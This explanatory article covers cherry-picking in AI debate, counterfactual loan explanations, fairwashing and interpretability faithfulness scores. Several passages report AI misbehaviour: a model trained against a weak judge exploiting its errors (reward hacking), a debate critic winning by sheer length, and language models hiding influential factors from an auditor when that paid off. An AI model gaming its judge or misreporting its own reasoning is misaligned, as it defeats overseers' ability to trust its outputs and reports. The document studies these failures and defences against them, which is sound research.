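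Hearing from two advocates with opposed interests isn't enough to correct the estimate if each piece of one side's evidence shifts it more than each piece of the other's. Suppose a sum has 9,000 terms, of which 3,000 equal 2 and 6,000 equal −1. The true total is 0, and so is the default estimate. If the advocates take turns, one showing a 2 and the other a −1, the estimate rises by 1 each round. After 3,000 rounds, the estimate is 3,000 and the first advocate has run out of terms. The second needs another 3,000 turns to bring it back to 0.

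In the earlier infinite series, with terms f(x)/xˢ, neither advocate would ever run out. Christiano and colleagues consider a version in which each f(x) is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. Each advocate starts with the largest terms available. The k-th 2 is near position 3k and the k-th −1 is near position 3k/2, so round k changes the estimate by about

2/(3k)ˢ − 1/(3k/2)ˢ = (2 − 2ˢ)/(3k)ˢ.

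This is positive whenever s is less than 1, and the changes add up without limit as the rounds continue. If s is 2/3, the true sum has a standard deviation of about 2.7, but the debate pushes the estimate to about 5.5 after 1,000 rounds and about 59 after a million.

A reader who knows how the advocates choose can correct for this. After a million rounds, the first advocate has shown every 2 among roughly the first three million terms, so any unseen term in that range must be −1. Including those unseen terms in the sum cancels the drift almost exactly. In this example, hearing both sides corrects the estimate only if the reader also knows the selection rules.

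### Experiments with AI advocates

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model judges between them. Researchers usually compare this with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer. In the human experiments below, that answer was wrong about half the time.

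Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found weak or no benefits when judges could see all the information. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that some of the earlier benefit came from debaters retrieving evidence for the judge. Such retrieval is the situation closest to cherry-picking, since the debaters choose which passages to quote.

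Two later experiments tested human judges who already held beliefs about the topic. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. The advocates were GPT-4o models with access to reference sources, and the judges could question them over three rounds. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

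Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across five conditions for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The questions covered little-known scientific and technological developments, and Claude Opus 4.5 models served as the advocates. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

| Experiment | Advocates | Correct before | Correct after |
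| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and colleagues | Two | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Two | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 experiment, hearing one advocate changed overall accuracy only slightly because two large effects nearly cancelled out. Accuracy rose from 62 to 84 percent when the advocate argued for the correct answer and fell from 61 to 37 percent when it argued for the wrong one. The judges knew they were hearing only one side and could ask questions, but about half of those who were initially right changed to the wrong answer after a lone advocate argued against them.

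Judges with mainstream views were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after hearing two advocates debate than after hearing only one. For sceptical judges, the difference was 4.7 points, which could easily be chance.

The larger gain in Carro and colleagues' experiment calls for some caution because the debate group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Some of the rise could come from unsure people switching answers. Another group, who read debates before discussing them with other people, also improved, from 52.0 to 63.0 percent, but the increase was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Discussion did not raise accuracy further. Combining separate judgments by vote worked better, with accuracy rising from 43.1 percent before the debates to 62.5 percent afterward.

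Human judges were still often wrong after a debate, but less often when they were highly confident. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 61.3 percent of judgments after a debate were correct, compared with 74.0 percent among judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

Carro and colleagues also had weaker AI models judge the debates, but these judges did not benefit as consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent, about as good as guessing.

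Elasky and colleagues found a possible reason for such differences. In their version, one model solves a programming or logic problem, and a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution. The critic can choose either side, so it is less like a hired advocate. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, and had no clear effect in the other two. The score averages how well the judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones.

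In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. The judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10 points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked much less once a critic was involved, treating its objection as testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but it makes sense that an opposing argument is useful if it points to something the judge can verify. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

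None of these experiments trained the advocates to win, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They rewarded a model when a weaker, unchanging judge accepted its solutions to mathematics problems. With no opponent, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic and 72.6 percent without it, compared with 77.3 percent for a model that learned from the correct answers.

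In early runs without a word limit, the critic's objections grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from explaining some objections properly. An advocate restricted to four digits has the same difficulty. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless the players are restricted.

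### Prover-estimator debate

A judge who hears both sides still depends on the honest side to find the flaw, and sometimes neither side can. Suppose a dishonest debater says that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. The debater divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Nine of these claims are true. A quick test proves that the number isn't prime, so both sides know that one claim is false. But finding it would mean factoring the number, which is infeasible, so an opponent who has to name the false claim will probably lose.

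Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One side, the prover, makes the arguments, and the other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator says how likely each answer is.
2. The prover breaks the question into a few smaller claims that would settle it. The estimator gives probabilities for all of them.
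3. The prover says whether the estimator's earlier probability was too high, too low or about right, given its new ones. The prover gains in proportion to the discrepancy if the direction is right and loses if it is wrong.
4. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats until a person can judge the claim directly.

In the prime factor example, the estimator can give each range a 10 percent chance of containing the factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so nine times out of ten it picks a range without the factor, and the estimator's probability is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover divides that range into ten again, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding the flaw among many claims.

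Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy the prover uses, some estimator can keep the prover's reward for wrong answers low without needing vastly more computation than the prover. But the computation required includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q claims per round, which is about a billion for ten claims, so each round must have only a few.

An honest prover can win if it knows the right answer to every smaller claim that might come up and the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, for some modest number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. Reversing the majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently,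 which led to an error in the main theorem that three of the authors found and corrected.

High values of ρ make the protocol less useful, because the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate with d levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, it is 1/256. The estimator's error has to be small compared with that reward, which takes more computation.

The sums that are easiest to distort by selection do badly on this measure. If the earlier sum of 10,000 terms of 0.01 or −0.01 has a true value of 1, then 5,050 terms are positive, and changing the sign of 50 of those, about 1 percent, would bring the sum to 0. Calculated as for the drug studies, ρ for the claim that the sum is positive is about 101. If the prover has no more stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim, because it can't distinguish such an argument from a false one.

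## Can an auditor detect a cherry-picked explanation of a decision?

Someone whose loan application is rejected usually hears only from the lender, which chooses how to explain the decision. A common choice is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, the lender might say that its model would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned €5,000 more. Anyone who can run the model can check this by entering the higher income. But an explanation that passes this check can still leave out what the applicant most wanted to know.

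One decision usually has several counterfactual explanations, as *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) noted in an early proposal for using them. A rejected loan applicant might have been approved with a higher income, a longer work history or some of each. Researchers generally prefer the smallest change, but some count the inputs that change (sparsity) and others measure the overall distance between the real and altered applicants (proximity). Some methods also look for an altered applicant who resembles real people (plausibility). Most methods take shortcuts instead of searching every possibility, so the same method can give a different explanation when someone changes its random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices.

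Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2023), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, compared ten methods for generating counterfactual explanations on 40 datasets. One dataset was Adult, a set of US census records that researchers use to train models to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For a 26-year-old widow below that threshold, one method changed only her capital gains, from 0 to 8,614. Another produced a 39-year-old man with the family role "wife", who had never married and had a master's degree.

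A company with all ten methods can usually find an explanation that leaves out a feature it doesn't want to mention. This was possible for every feature in every case tested on Adult, and for an average of 99.6 percent of features across the 40 datasets. These figures are for leaving out one feature at a time; leaving out several at once is harder. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) had already warned that explanations of this type give decision makers "unchecked power".

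### A definition of cherry-picking

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks Bob why his model turned down her loan application. Bob says she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, and when she reapplies two years later, after a raise, she gets the loan. But she would also have got it the first time if she had been a man. Bob has said that he prefers explanations with fewer changes, and this explanation changes only her gender, but he withholds it because it would reveal that the model uses gender.

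Their definition starts from a specification: the models, the explanation methods and the criterion for ranking explanations. For an applicant x, the candidates are all the explanations that the methods produce for the models,

E(x) = { A_f(x) : f is one of the models, A is one of the methods }.

The criterion ranks the candidate explanations, and a fixed rule breaks ties. A reported explanation is cherry-picked if it is not ranked first. Each random seed counts as a separate method, so a provider who runs one program with ten seeds has up to ten candidates.

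This definition doesn't depend on motive, so a bug that returned the second-best explanation would count as cherry-picking. But if Bob had adopted a rule in advance never to mention gender, and followed it, his explanation to Alice might not count, although she would be no better informed. Hinns and colleagues assume that the specification is sound and fixed beforehand, and leave open whether it is fair.

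### Choosing the criterion afterwards

A provider who can choose the criterion after seeing the candidates can easily get around the definition. Hinns and colleagues illustrate this with a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The model rejects her but would accept any of the five altered applicants below.

| Candidate | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Inputs changed | Distance score |
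| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | −1.044 |
| 2 | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | −1.500 |
| 3 | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | −1.025 |
| 4 | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | −1.470 |
| 5 | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | −1.803 |

If the criterion is the fewest changes, candidate 1 comes first, and it changes her gender. A lender that wants to avoid mentioning gender has to report candidate 2 or 3, which would be cherry-picking. (The paper has the lender choose candidate 4 at this point, apparently by mistake, since that one changes gender too.)

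Suppose the lender instead says that it ranks explanations by distance. It scales income and age so that the lowest value in the example is 0 and the highest is 1, and it counts a change of gender or job type as 1. Candidate 1 moves 0.3 on income and 1 on gender, so its distance is √(0.09 + 1) = 1.044. Candidate 3 moves 0.1 on income, 1 on job type and 0.2 on age, so its distance is √(0.01 + 1 + 0.04) = 1.025. The score is the negative of the distance, so candidate 3 now ranks first. The lender can report it and claim to have followed the stated criterion. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance", because the lender leaves out the criterion it really used.

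The new ranking is fragile. Adding up the separate movements, another standard way to measure distance, gives 1.3 for both candidates 1 and 3. And if candidate 4 had an income of €40,000 instead of €35,000, the income scale would be wider and candidate 1 would come first, by −1.020 to −1.022, even though candidates 1 and 3 had not changed. A lender with this many reasonable criteria to choose from has a good chance of finding one that suits it.

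The lender could also defend candidate 3 as better advice. Brughmans and colleagues point out that an explanation is of little use to an applicant if following it would mean changing her gender. That is a fair point if she wants to know how to get a loan next time. Candidate 1 is far more informative about whether the model discriminates, though it doesn't settle the question because it also changes her income. An auditor who can query the model could change only her income, to €28,000; if the model still rejects her, gender made the difference.

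### What the auditor can see

Hinns and colleagues consider three levels of access:

- With full procedural access, the auditor has the stated models, methods and criterion, along with the code and seeds, and can rerun everything.
- With partial procedural access, something is missing, such as a seed or the model itself, so the auditor has to estimate which candidates the provider could have had.
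- With explanation-only access, the auditor has nothing but the explanations, as when rejected customers or journalists pool the ones they have received.

Even with full access, an auditor can check only what the provider states. If the provider tried other seeds or methods and didn't report them, rerunning the stated procedure won't reveal them.

To test whether an auditor with full access could detect cherry-picking, Hinns and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on the Adult data. They ran DiCE, a program that generates counterfactual explanations, with ten seeds. Their hypothetical provider secretly avoided explanations that changed the sex, relationship or marital status features.

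When the provider claimed to rank explanations by distance, the auditor detected the cherry-picking within the first ten test cases, because some of the reported explanations were not the closest available. When the provider claimed to prefer the fewest changes, none of the first ten cases revealed the cherry-picking, but eight of the first 100 did. At that rate, an audit of only ten cases would miss it about 43 percent of the time.

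The choice of criterion matters so much because of ties. Two explanations rarely have exactly the same distance, but many change the same number of inputs, and a provider can pick whichever of those it likes. A stated tie-breaking rule would remove some of this freedom.

An auditor with partial access cannot count on cherry-picked explanations scoring worse. Hinns and colleagues tested this by letting DiCE change any feature in some runs and only non-sensitive features in others. They tried 50 seeds for the model and 50 for the explanation search, each with and without the restriction, for a total of 200 runs that all explained decisions about the same 500 people. When paired by seed, the restricted search scored better in 25 of the 100 pairs, changing fewer inputs on average.

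DiCE's random mode first tries replacing one feature's value with another person's, then two, and so on, and stops at the first success. Removing some features from the search can lead it to a shorter explanation that it would otherwise have missed.

Distance and plausibility scores varied about as much. Changing the seed often moved the scores more than the cherry-picking did, and switching between DiCE's methods moved them more than changing the seed did.

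These results are for one dataset, one type of model and one family of explanation methods. The restriction did affect scores, since it usually made explanations longer. Someone who could run both versions dozens of times would see the difference, but an auditor normally has one set of reported explanations, and its average score looks like that of an honest run.

An auditor could ignore the scores and count how often the explanations mention sex. If unrestricted runs mention it regularly, 500 explanations that never do would be suspicious. But the provider could reply that it leaves out anything applicants can't change, which many people would consider sensible.

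### When detection is impossible

Hinns and colleagues prove that nobody can detect cherry-picking if the models, methods and criteria are unrestricted. Every explanation someone could write down is then a candidate, because some combination of model and method would produce it. To clear the provider, the auditor would have to show that no candidate ranks above the reported one, and there is no general procedure for doing that when the criterion is also unknown.

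The proof is short because its assumptions strongly favor the provider. Real auditors normally know something about the procedure, but clearing a provider can still mean checking every candidate, while a single higher-ranked candidate is enough to expose cherry-picking. In the loan example, with whole-euro incomes up to €100,000 and ages up to 100, there are about 40 million possible applicants.

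An auditor who knows the model and the criterion can have a much smaller search to do. If the criterion is the fewest changes, the auditor can show that no explanation uses fewer than two changes by testing each change on its own, which takes about 100,000 queries in this example. The provider can still choose among the explanations with two changes.

A limit on the model's complexity can also help. Hinns and colleagues measure complexity by VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. Linear models with two inputs have a VC dimension of 3 because they can separate three suitably placed points into any two groups, but can't do this for any set of four points.

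Suppose a lender says it uses a linear model of income and gender. It tells a rejected woman that she would have got the loan with an income above 50,000, and a rejected man that he would have got it with an income below 50,000. In a linear model, extra income either always helps or always hurts, so these explanations can't both come from the model the lender described. They could come from a model that accepts women only above 50,000 and men only below it.

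This matters in practice because retail banks have long used linear scorecards, although the law doesn't generally require them to. But the test catches false statements about the model, which are closer to fabrication than to selection. A lender whose model really is linear and penalises women could still report only the explanations about income, and all of them would be consistent with the model.

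### Fairwashing

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues studied a broader version of this problem in *Fairwashing* (2019), before anyone had defined cherry-picking for counterfactual explanations. They coined the word "fairwashing" for giving the false impression that a model respects ethical values such as fairness. They worked with surrogates, simple models that imitate a complicated one to explain it. On the Adult data, the original model's rate of favourable predictions differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. They generated 50 surrogates at each of 12 settings, kept those with at most half that gap, and picked the one that agreed with the original most often. It agreed on 90.8 percent of decisions but had a gap of only 5.8 points. Gender was the second most important input to the original model but the least important to the surrogate.

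A provider can also invent an explanation. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares this to a club bouncer who turns people away for the colour of their skin but gives another reason. The paper proves that one explanation is never enough to expose a careful liar, because a model that doesn't discriminate could always have made the same decision. An auditor can expose the provider by finding two applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature and get different decisions, but such pairs can be hard to find. In a test on German credit data, changing the input for sex and marital status altered only 0.27 percent of decisions. At that rate, an auditor would have to test about 1,700 pairs for a 99 percent chance of finding one. The paper gives 2,555, which corresponds to a 99.9 percent chance.

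Later attacks were harder to spot. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that a fairwashed surrogate could also justify decisions about people it wasn't built to explain. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues trained the model itself so that its counterfactual explanations looked fair to auditors, but a slight change to the input gave one group a much easier route to approval (*Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, 2021).

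Researchers have made some progress on detection. In *Washing The Unwashable* (2022), Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues noticed that, to look fairer than the original model, a surrogate usually has to make opposite errors for the two groups. For example, it might approve more women and fewer men than the original does. Their test, FRAUD-Detect, compares the surrogate's errors for each group and flags the surrogate if the difference exceeds a threshold.

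The threshold can't be zero, because even an honestly built surrogate tends to understate unfairness. If, in both groups, it approves 90 percent of the people the original model approved and 10 percent of those it rejected, a gap of 13 points shrinks to 10.4. In one test on data about criminal reoffending, the original model had a gap of 21.4 points. With a threshold of 0.2, a surrogate with no gap could pass. With a threshold of 0.1, the fairest surrogate that could pass had a gap of 10.7 points, so a company could still hide half the unfairness.

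*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) describes a different approach, in which the auditor compares a company's answers with a second source of data. On the Adult dataset, the auditor had an 80 percent chance of detecting fairwashing when the company flipped decisions at random and a 57 percent chance when it shifted scores.

*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tests a quality measure called AXE on explanations that name a model's most important input. In a replication of an earlier attack, AXE always scored correct explanations above manipulated ones. This works when the manipulated explanations are wrong, but it is unlikely to help with the loan example, where all five explanations are correct.

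### Checking only what the explanation mentions

Language models can explain their own decisions, but an auditor may only have time to check part of an explanation. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a setup in which a model scores each factor in a question from 0 to 1 for its influence on the answer. The auditor replaces a factor three times, measures how often the answer changes, and penalises the model by the squared difference between that rate and its score.

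Spending most of the checks on the factors the model scores as important rewards it for leaving out others that matter. Suppose a factor changes the answer half the time. An accurate score of 0.5 still brings an average penalty of about 0.08 per check, because three tries give only a rough estimate. A score of 0 would bring an average penalty of 0.33 per check, but the auditor never checks factors with a score of 0.

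Under this rule, a simulated agent that maximised its expected payoff scored 36.9 percent of factors as 0. It was fully honest when the choice of checks didn't depend on its report, and about 98 percent honest when this was true of only a tenth of the checks. Five commercial language models also overwhelmingly hid factors when the researchers showed them the payoffs. They adapted much less when they had to work out the best strategy from a description of the rule.

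Making a tenth of the checks independent of the report may not be enough when several factors each have a partial influence. If two of five factors each change the answer half the time, Zhang and colleagues' formulas imply that an honest report beats a report of all zeros only when more than about 45 percent of the checks are independent.

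## Can a high interpretability score hide a wrong account of a network?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network's internal parts compute. For example, a researcher might claim that one part of a language model responds to plural nouns, then score how well that claim fits the network. The score is a proxy for faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the network computes. A researcher who tries many explanations and keeps the highest-scoring one is optimising the proxy, and may end up with an explanation that scores well but is wrong.

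### How causal scrubbing works

Researchers used to design a separate test for almost every claim about how a network works. In 2022, *Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, proposed one test for nearly all of them. It drew on the Alignment Research Center's work and treated an explanation as a heuristic argument.

An explanation of a network implies that some changes inside it make no difference, and the test relies on this. For example, if a part only checks whether a number is greater than 3, its activation (the numbers it outputs) for an input of 5 should be interchangeable with its activation for an input of 8.

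A worked example comes from Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Redwood's longer account of the method. A network receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks the second, and part D checks whether at least one of them passed. Part C and the third number don't matter. The test works as follows:

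1. Draw the network as a graph of connected parts and the hypothesis as a smaller graph, and state which parts correspond.
2. Pick an input, such as (5, 6, 7), and note its correct answer.
3. Work backward from the output. For each part in the hypothesis, randomly pick another input that gives the same result at that step. For A, this could be (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. Continue backward from the new input in the same way.
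4. For each part that the hypothesis leaves out, such as C, use its activation on a random input.
5. Run the network with all these replacements at once and calculate the loss, which measures how far the output is from the correct answer to the original input.
6. Repeat this many times and average the losses.

If the hypothesis is right, the replacements shouldn't change the average loss. Chan and colleagues report the result as the share of loss recovered:

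loss recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_original) × 100%

L_original is the loss of the untouched network, and L_scrubbed is the loss after the replacements. L_shuffled is the loss when the researchers match the network's outputs with the answers to randomly chosen other inputs. A score of 100 percent means the replacements did not raise the average loss, and 0 percent means they raised it as much as shuffling did.

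An explanation can score 100 percent by saying almost nothing. If the hypothesis is only that the network's output represents its answer, the test can swap only outputs that give the same answer, so the loss stays the same. The score therefore means little without knowing how specific the hypothesis is. (Compact proofs and surprise accounting, two other ways to score explanations, also count how long the explanation is.)

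This matters when researchers revise a hypothesis to raise its score. Redwood studied induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue repeated sequences. A simple hypothesis about them recovered 35 percent of the loss. After the researchers revised it to include more pathways for information, it recovered 86 percent. The new pathways may well be real, but including each one also rules out some of the replacements the test could make, so part of the gain could come from making a weaker claim.

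### Worse than a constant answer

Chan and colleagues also tested an explanation of a small network that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. In a balanced string, every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket after it. According to the explanation, some parts of the network check that the string starts with an opening bracket and contains equal numbers of each kind. Another part reads from right to left and checks that opening brackets never outnumber closing ones.

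| | Loss | Loss recovered | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untouched network | 0.0003 | 100% | 99.99% |
| Explanation of what the last parts check | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Same, plus how they get their information | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| A constant answer | 0.573 | 87% | 74% |
| Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The constant answer ignores the brackets and always gives a 26 percent chance of balance, because 26 percent of the strings are balanced. Its loss is −(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) = 0.573, which would recover 87 percent on Redwood's scale, more than the 72 percent for the most detailed explanation.

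The 72 percent score looks respectable because the baseline is poor. The network assigns nearly all of its probability to one answer each time, so shuffling its outputs produces a high-confidence wrong answer 39 percent of the time. Each of those mistakes has a loss of about 11, compared with 0.69 for a fifty-fifty guess.

The researchers agreed that they should have reported the constant answer's result, but they still considered the explanation meaningful. The scrubbed network keeps the original's extreme confidence, so its mistakes add a lot to its loss. They expected its loss to fall well below the constant's if its confidence were adjusted to fit the data. Accuracy gives their view some support, since the scrubbed network is right 82 percent of the time and the constant 74 percent. They chose the shuffled baseline because they wanted to explain why the network makes the guesses it does,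 rather than how to guess well. A critic replied that nobody else should be expected to care about a worse-than-constant result without a very thorough justification.

Another of their results shows that little of a score may come from the claim being tested. One version of the explanation, in which two parts of the network rely on an earlier part's bracket count, scored 88 percent. When the researchers gave that earlier part a random input instead, the score fell only to 84 percent.

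One of the Redwood Research authors wrote some months later that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret these numbers. In a later review, an author called the negative results the work's main contribution and said those results had led the team to abandon interpretability research.

### Errors that cancel

Another team, using Redwood's software, tested causal scrubbing on small artificial programs whose workings they knew. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and the team tried all 24 possible orders as hypotheses. Swapping the first two digits changes no intermediate sum, and the hypothesis with only that swap scored as well as the true one. The other orders scored worse, and their loss rose with the number of steps they got wrong.

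The test failed on a program that made mistakes. It added up a list of numbers, the last of which was always +1 or −1, and then wrongly added 2. Its average error was therefore 2. The false hypothesis was that the program ignores the last number. To test it, causal scrubbing replaces the last number with one from a random list, so the error becomes

2 + (new last number) − (original last number).

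The error is 0 a quarter of the time, 4 a quarter of the time, and still 2 otherwise. The average is unchanged, so the false hypothesis recovers 100 percent of the loss. This cancellation is more likely when a network performs poorly, because the replacements can then improve some answers while making others worse.

Some hypotheses pass causal scrubbing because they give the right results for the wrong reasons. A program that checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y gives the same answers as one that checks whether x is greater than y, as long as both numbers are positive. If the hypothesis treats the comparison as a single step, causal scrubbing can't distinguish the two programs. Their answers differ when x is −1 and y is 2, so someone who tested only positive numbers could badly mispredict what the program does with negative ones. Breaking the hypothesis into smaller steps can reveal the difference.

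Nearly correct explanations are also hard to tell from correct ones. In the bracket study, a first version of the explanation left out the check on the opening bracket and recovered 88 percent. Adding the check raised this to 93 percent, but the researchers noted that no one could have told from the first score alone that anything was missing.

### Letting an adversary add a hypothesis

As a remedy, Redwood proposes letting an adversary add a second hypothesis, chosen to change the result as much as possible. Each replacement must then be acceptable under both hypotheses. If the original hypothesis is right, adding the second shouldn't change the result, because all the replacements the original allowed were harmless.

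Suppose a network receives two bits, and the correct answer is 1 if they differ. The network outputs the first bit, so it is right half the time. A researcher claims it outputs the second bit. Scrubbing then swaps inputs that have the same second bit. This makes the output random, but it is still right half the time.

The adversary adds the hypothesis, which doesn't have to be true, that the network checks whether both bits are 1. The test can still swap 00 and 10, and gets half of those wrong, but it can no longer swap 01 and 11. The network gets both of those wrong, so the error rate rises from 50 to 75 percent, which exposes the false claim.

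This doesn't work for the adding program, because scrubbing still inserts +1 and −1 in their usual proportions no matter how the adversary restricts the replacements. The average error stays at 2. A stronger adversary could choose the worst permitted replacement for each list. It would change every −1 to +1 and leave every +1 the same, raising the average error to 3. With the team's baseline of 6, the loss recovered would fall from 100 to 75 percent.

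Another way to catch cancellation is to compare the losses on each input instead of their averages. Redwood's researchers have done this too, but they disagree about how useful it is. One objection is that networks contain random interference, and an explanation of average performance shouldn't score lower for leaving it out. The counterargument is that a mechanism with no net effect on the test data might matter a great deal on new data. The counterargument is stronger when the goal is to predict how a network will behave in a new setting.

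An adversary also has to find the flaw, which can be as hard as finding the false claim in a debate. Even without an adversary, the computation can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. Researchers can also rewrite the network in any mathematically equivalent form before testing it, which gives them more hypotheses to choose from. For instance, they can split a part's output into a predicted value and a remainder, then claim that only the prediction matters. Chan and colleagues call this freedom one of the biggest theoretical problems with their approach.

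### Newer tests of circuits

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, still counts causal scrubbing among methods that give stronger evidence than observation alone. Much recent work instead scores circuits, subsets of a network's parts and connections that supposedly produce some behaviour. A typical test keeps the circuit intact and replaces activity elsewhere in the network with zeros, averages or activations from other inputs. The faithfulness score measures how much of the behaviour remains.

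The choice of replacement can determine which circuit scores higher. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) edited known circuits to make alternatives of equal size, then compared their faithfulness scores with how well each circuit reproduced behaviour on new examples. All three types of replacement sometimes gave the worse circuit the higher score. When this happened with zeros as the replacement, the higher-scoring circuit did about 25 percentage points worse on average in each of two tasks. That average covers only the misranked pairs, so it shows how large the errors were, not how often they occurred.

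Extra connections can also inflate the test score. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that most studies keep every outgoing connection of the selected parts, including ones that the search for the circuit never identified. A good average can also hide failures on individual inputs, as it does in causal scrubbing.

Newer tools try to make a misleading circuit harder to pass off by checking it in several ways. *CircuitKIT* (2026) scores circuits on six measures, and checks, among other things, whether rewording the input changes the result. *MechRL* (2026) trains programs to search for circuits and treats a high faithfulness score as a possible artefact of that reward, a problem that can also arise when developers train a model on the faithfulness of its own explanations. It therefore checks three more things:

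- The circuit contains parts that people had already identified as important.
- Removing the circuit destroys the behaviour.
- A random circuit of the same size doesn't reproduce the behaviour.

The random circuit is useful because it shows how much of the score comes from size alone. But even if removing the circuit makes the behaviour collapse, the explanations of its parts may still be wrong.

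Programs often scan many candidate circuits and use the results to decide what to try next, which can make an ordinary estimate misleading. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) presents a method for calculating margins of error that account for this. These margins protect against lucky results, but not against a scoring rule that favours the wrong circuit.

An interpretable circuit is not necessarily a complete account of the network. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with few connections so that their circuits are easier to read, but the paper calls these circuits "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". The researchers tested each circuit by replacing activity outside it with averages, and checked that removing the circuit's own parts ruined performance. In early experiments, patching in activations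 from other inputs made good scores much easier to get, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying. Reporting only those scores would have made the work look more successful.

### How automatic labels get their scores

Many researchers study features instead of individual parts. A feature is a direction in a network's activity, meaning a pattern across many of its internal numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activity from a small number of features at a time. One model can have between 100,000 and 10 million features, too many to label by hand.

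Researchers usually label a feature by showing a language model the texts that activate it most and asking for a short description, such as "plural nouns". A second language model, the judge, reads this label and some new texts, and predicts which of them activate the feature. The label's score depends on how often the judge is right.

A label can do well on this test without singling out the feature it describes. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) uses the term "descriptive collision" for cases where several features have the same label. If two features share a label and are active on the same test texts, they must get the same score, because the score depends only on the label and those activations. Real features rarely match so exactly, but a feature's score still doesn't measure how many other features its label would fit.

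McCann measured collision in 722 features that human experts had labelled in two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Of these, 593 had exactly the same label as at least one other feature, a collision rate of 82.1 percent. There were only 235 different labels, and "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. On average, knowing a feature's label leaves about as much uncertainty over which feature it is as a choice among seven equally likely features.

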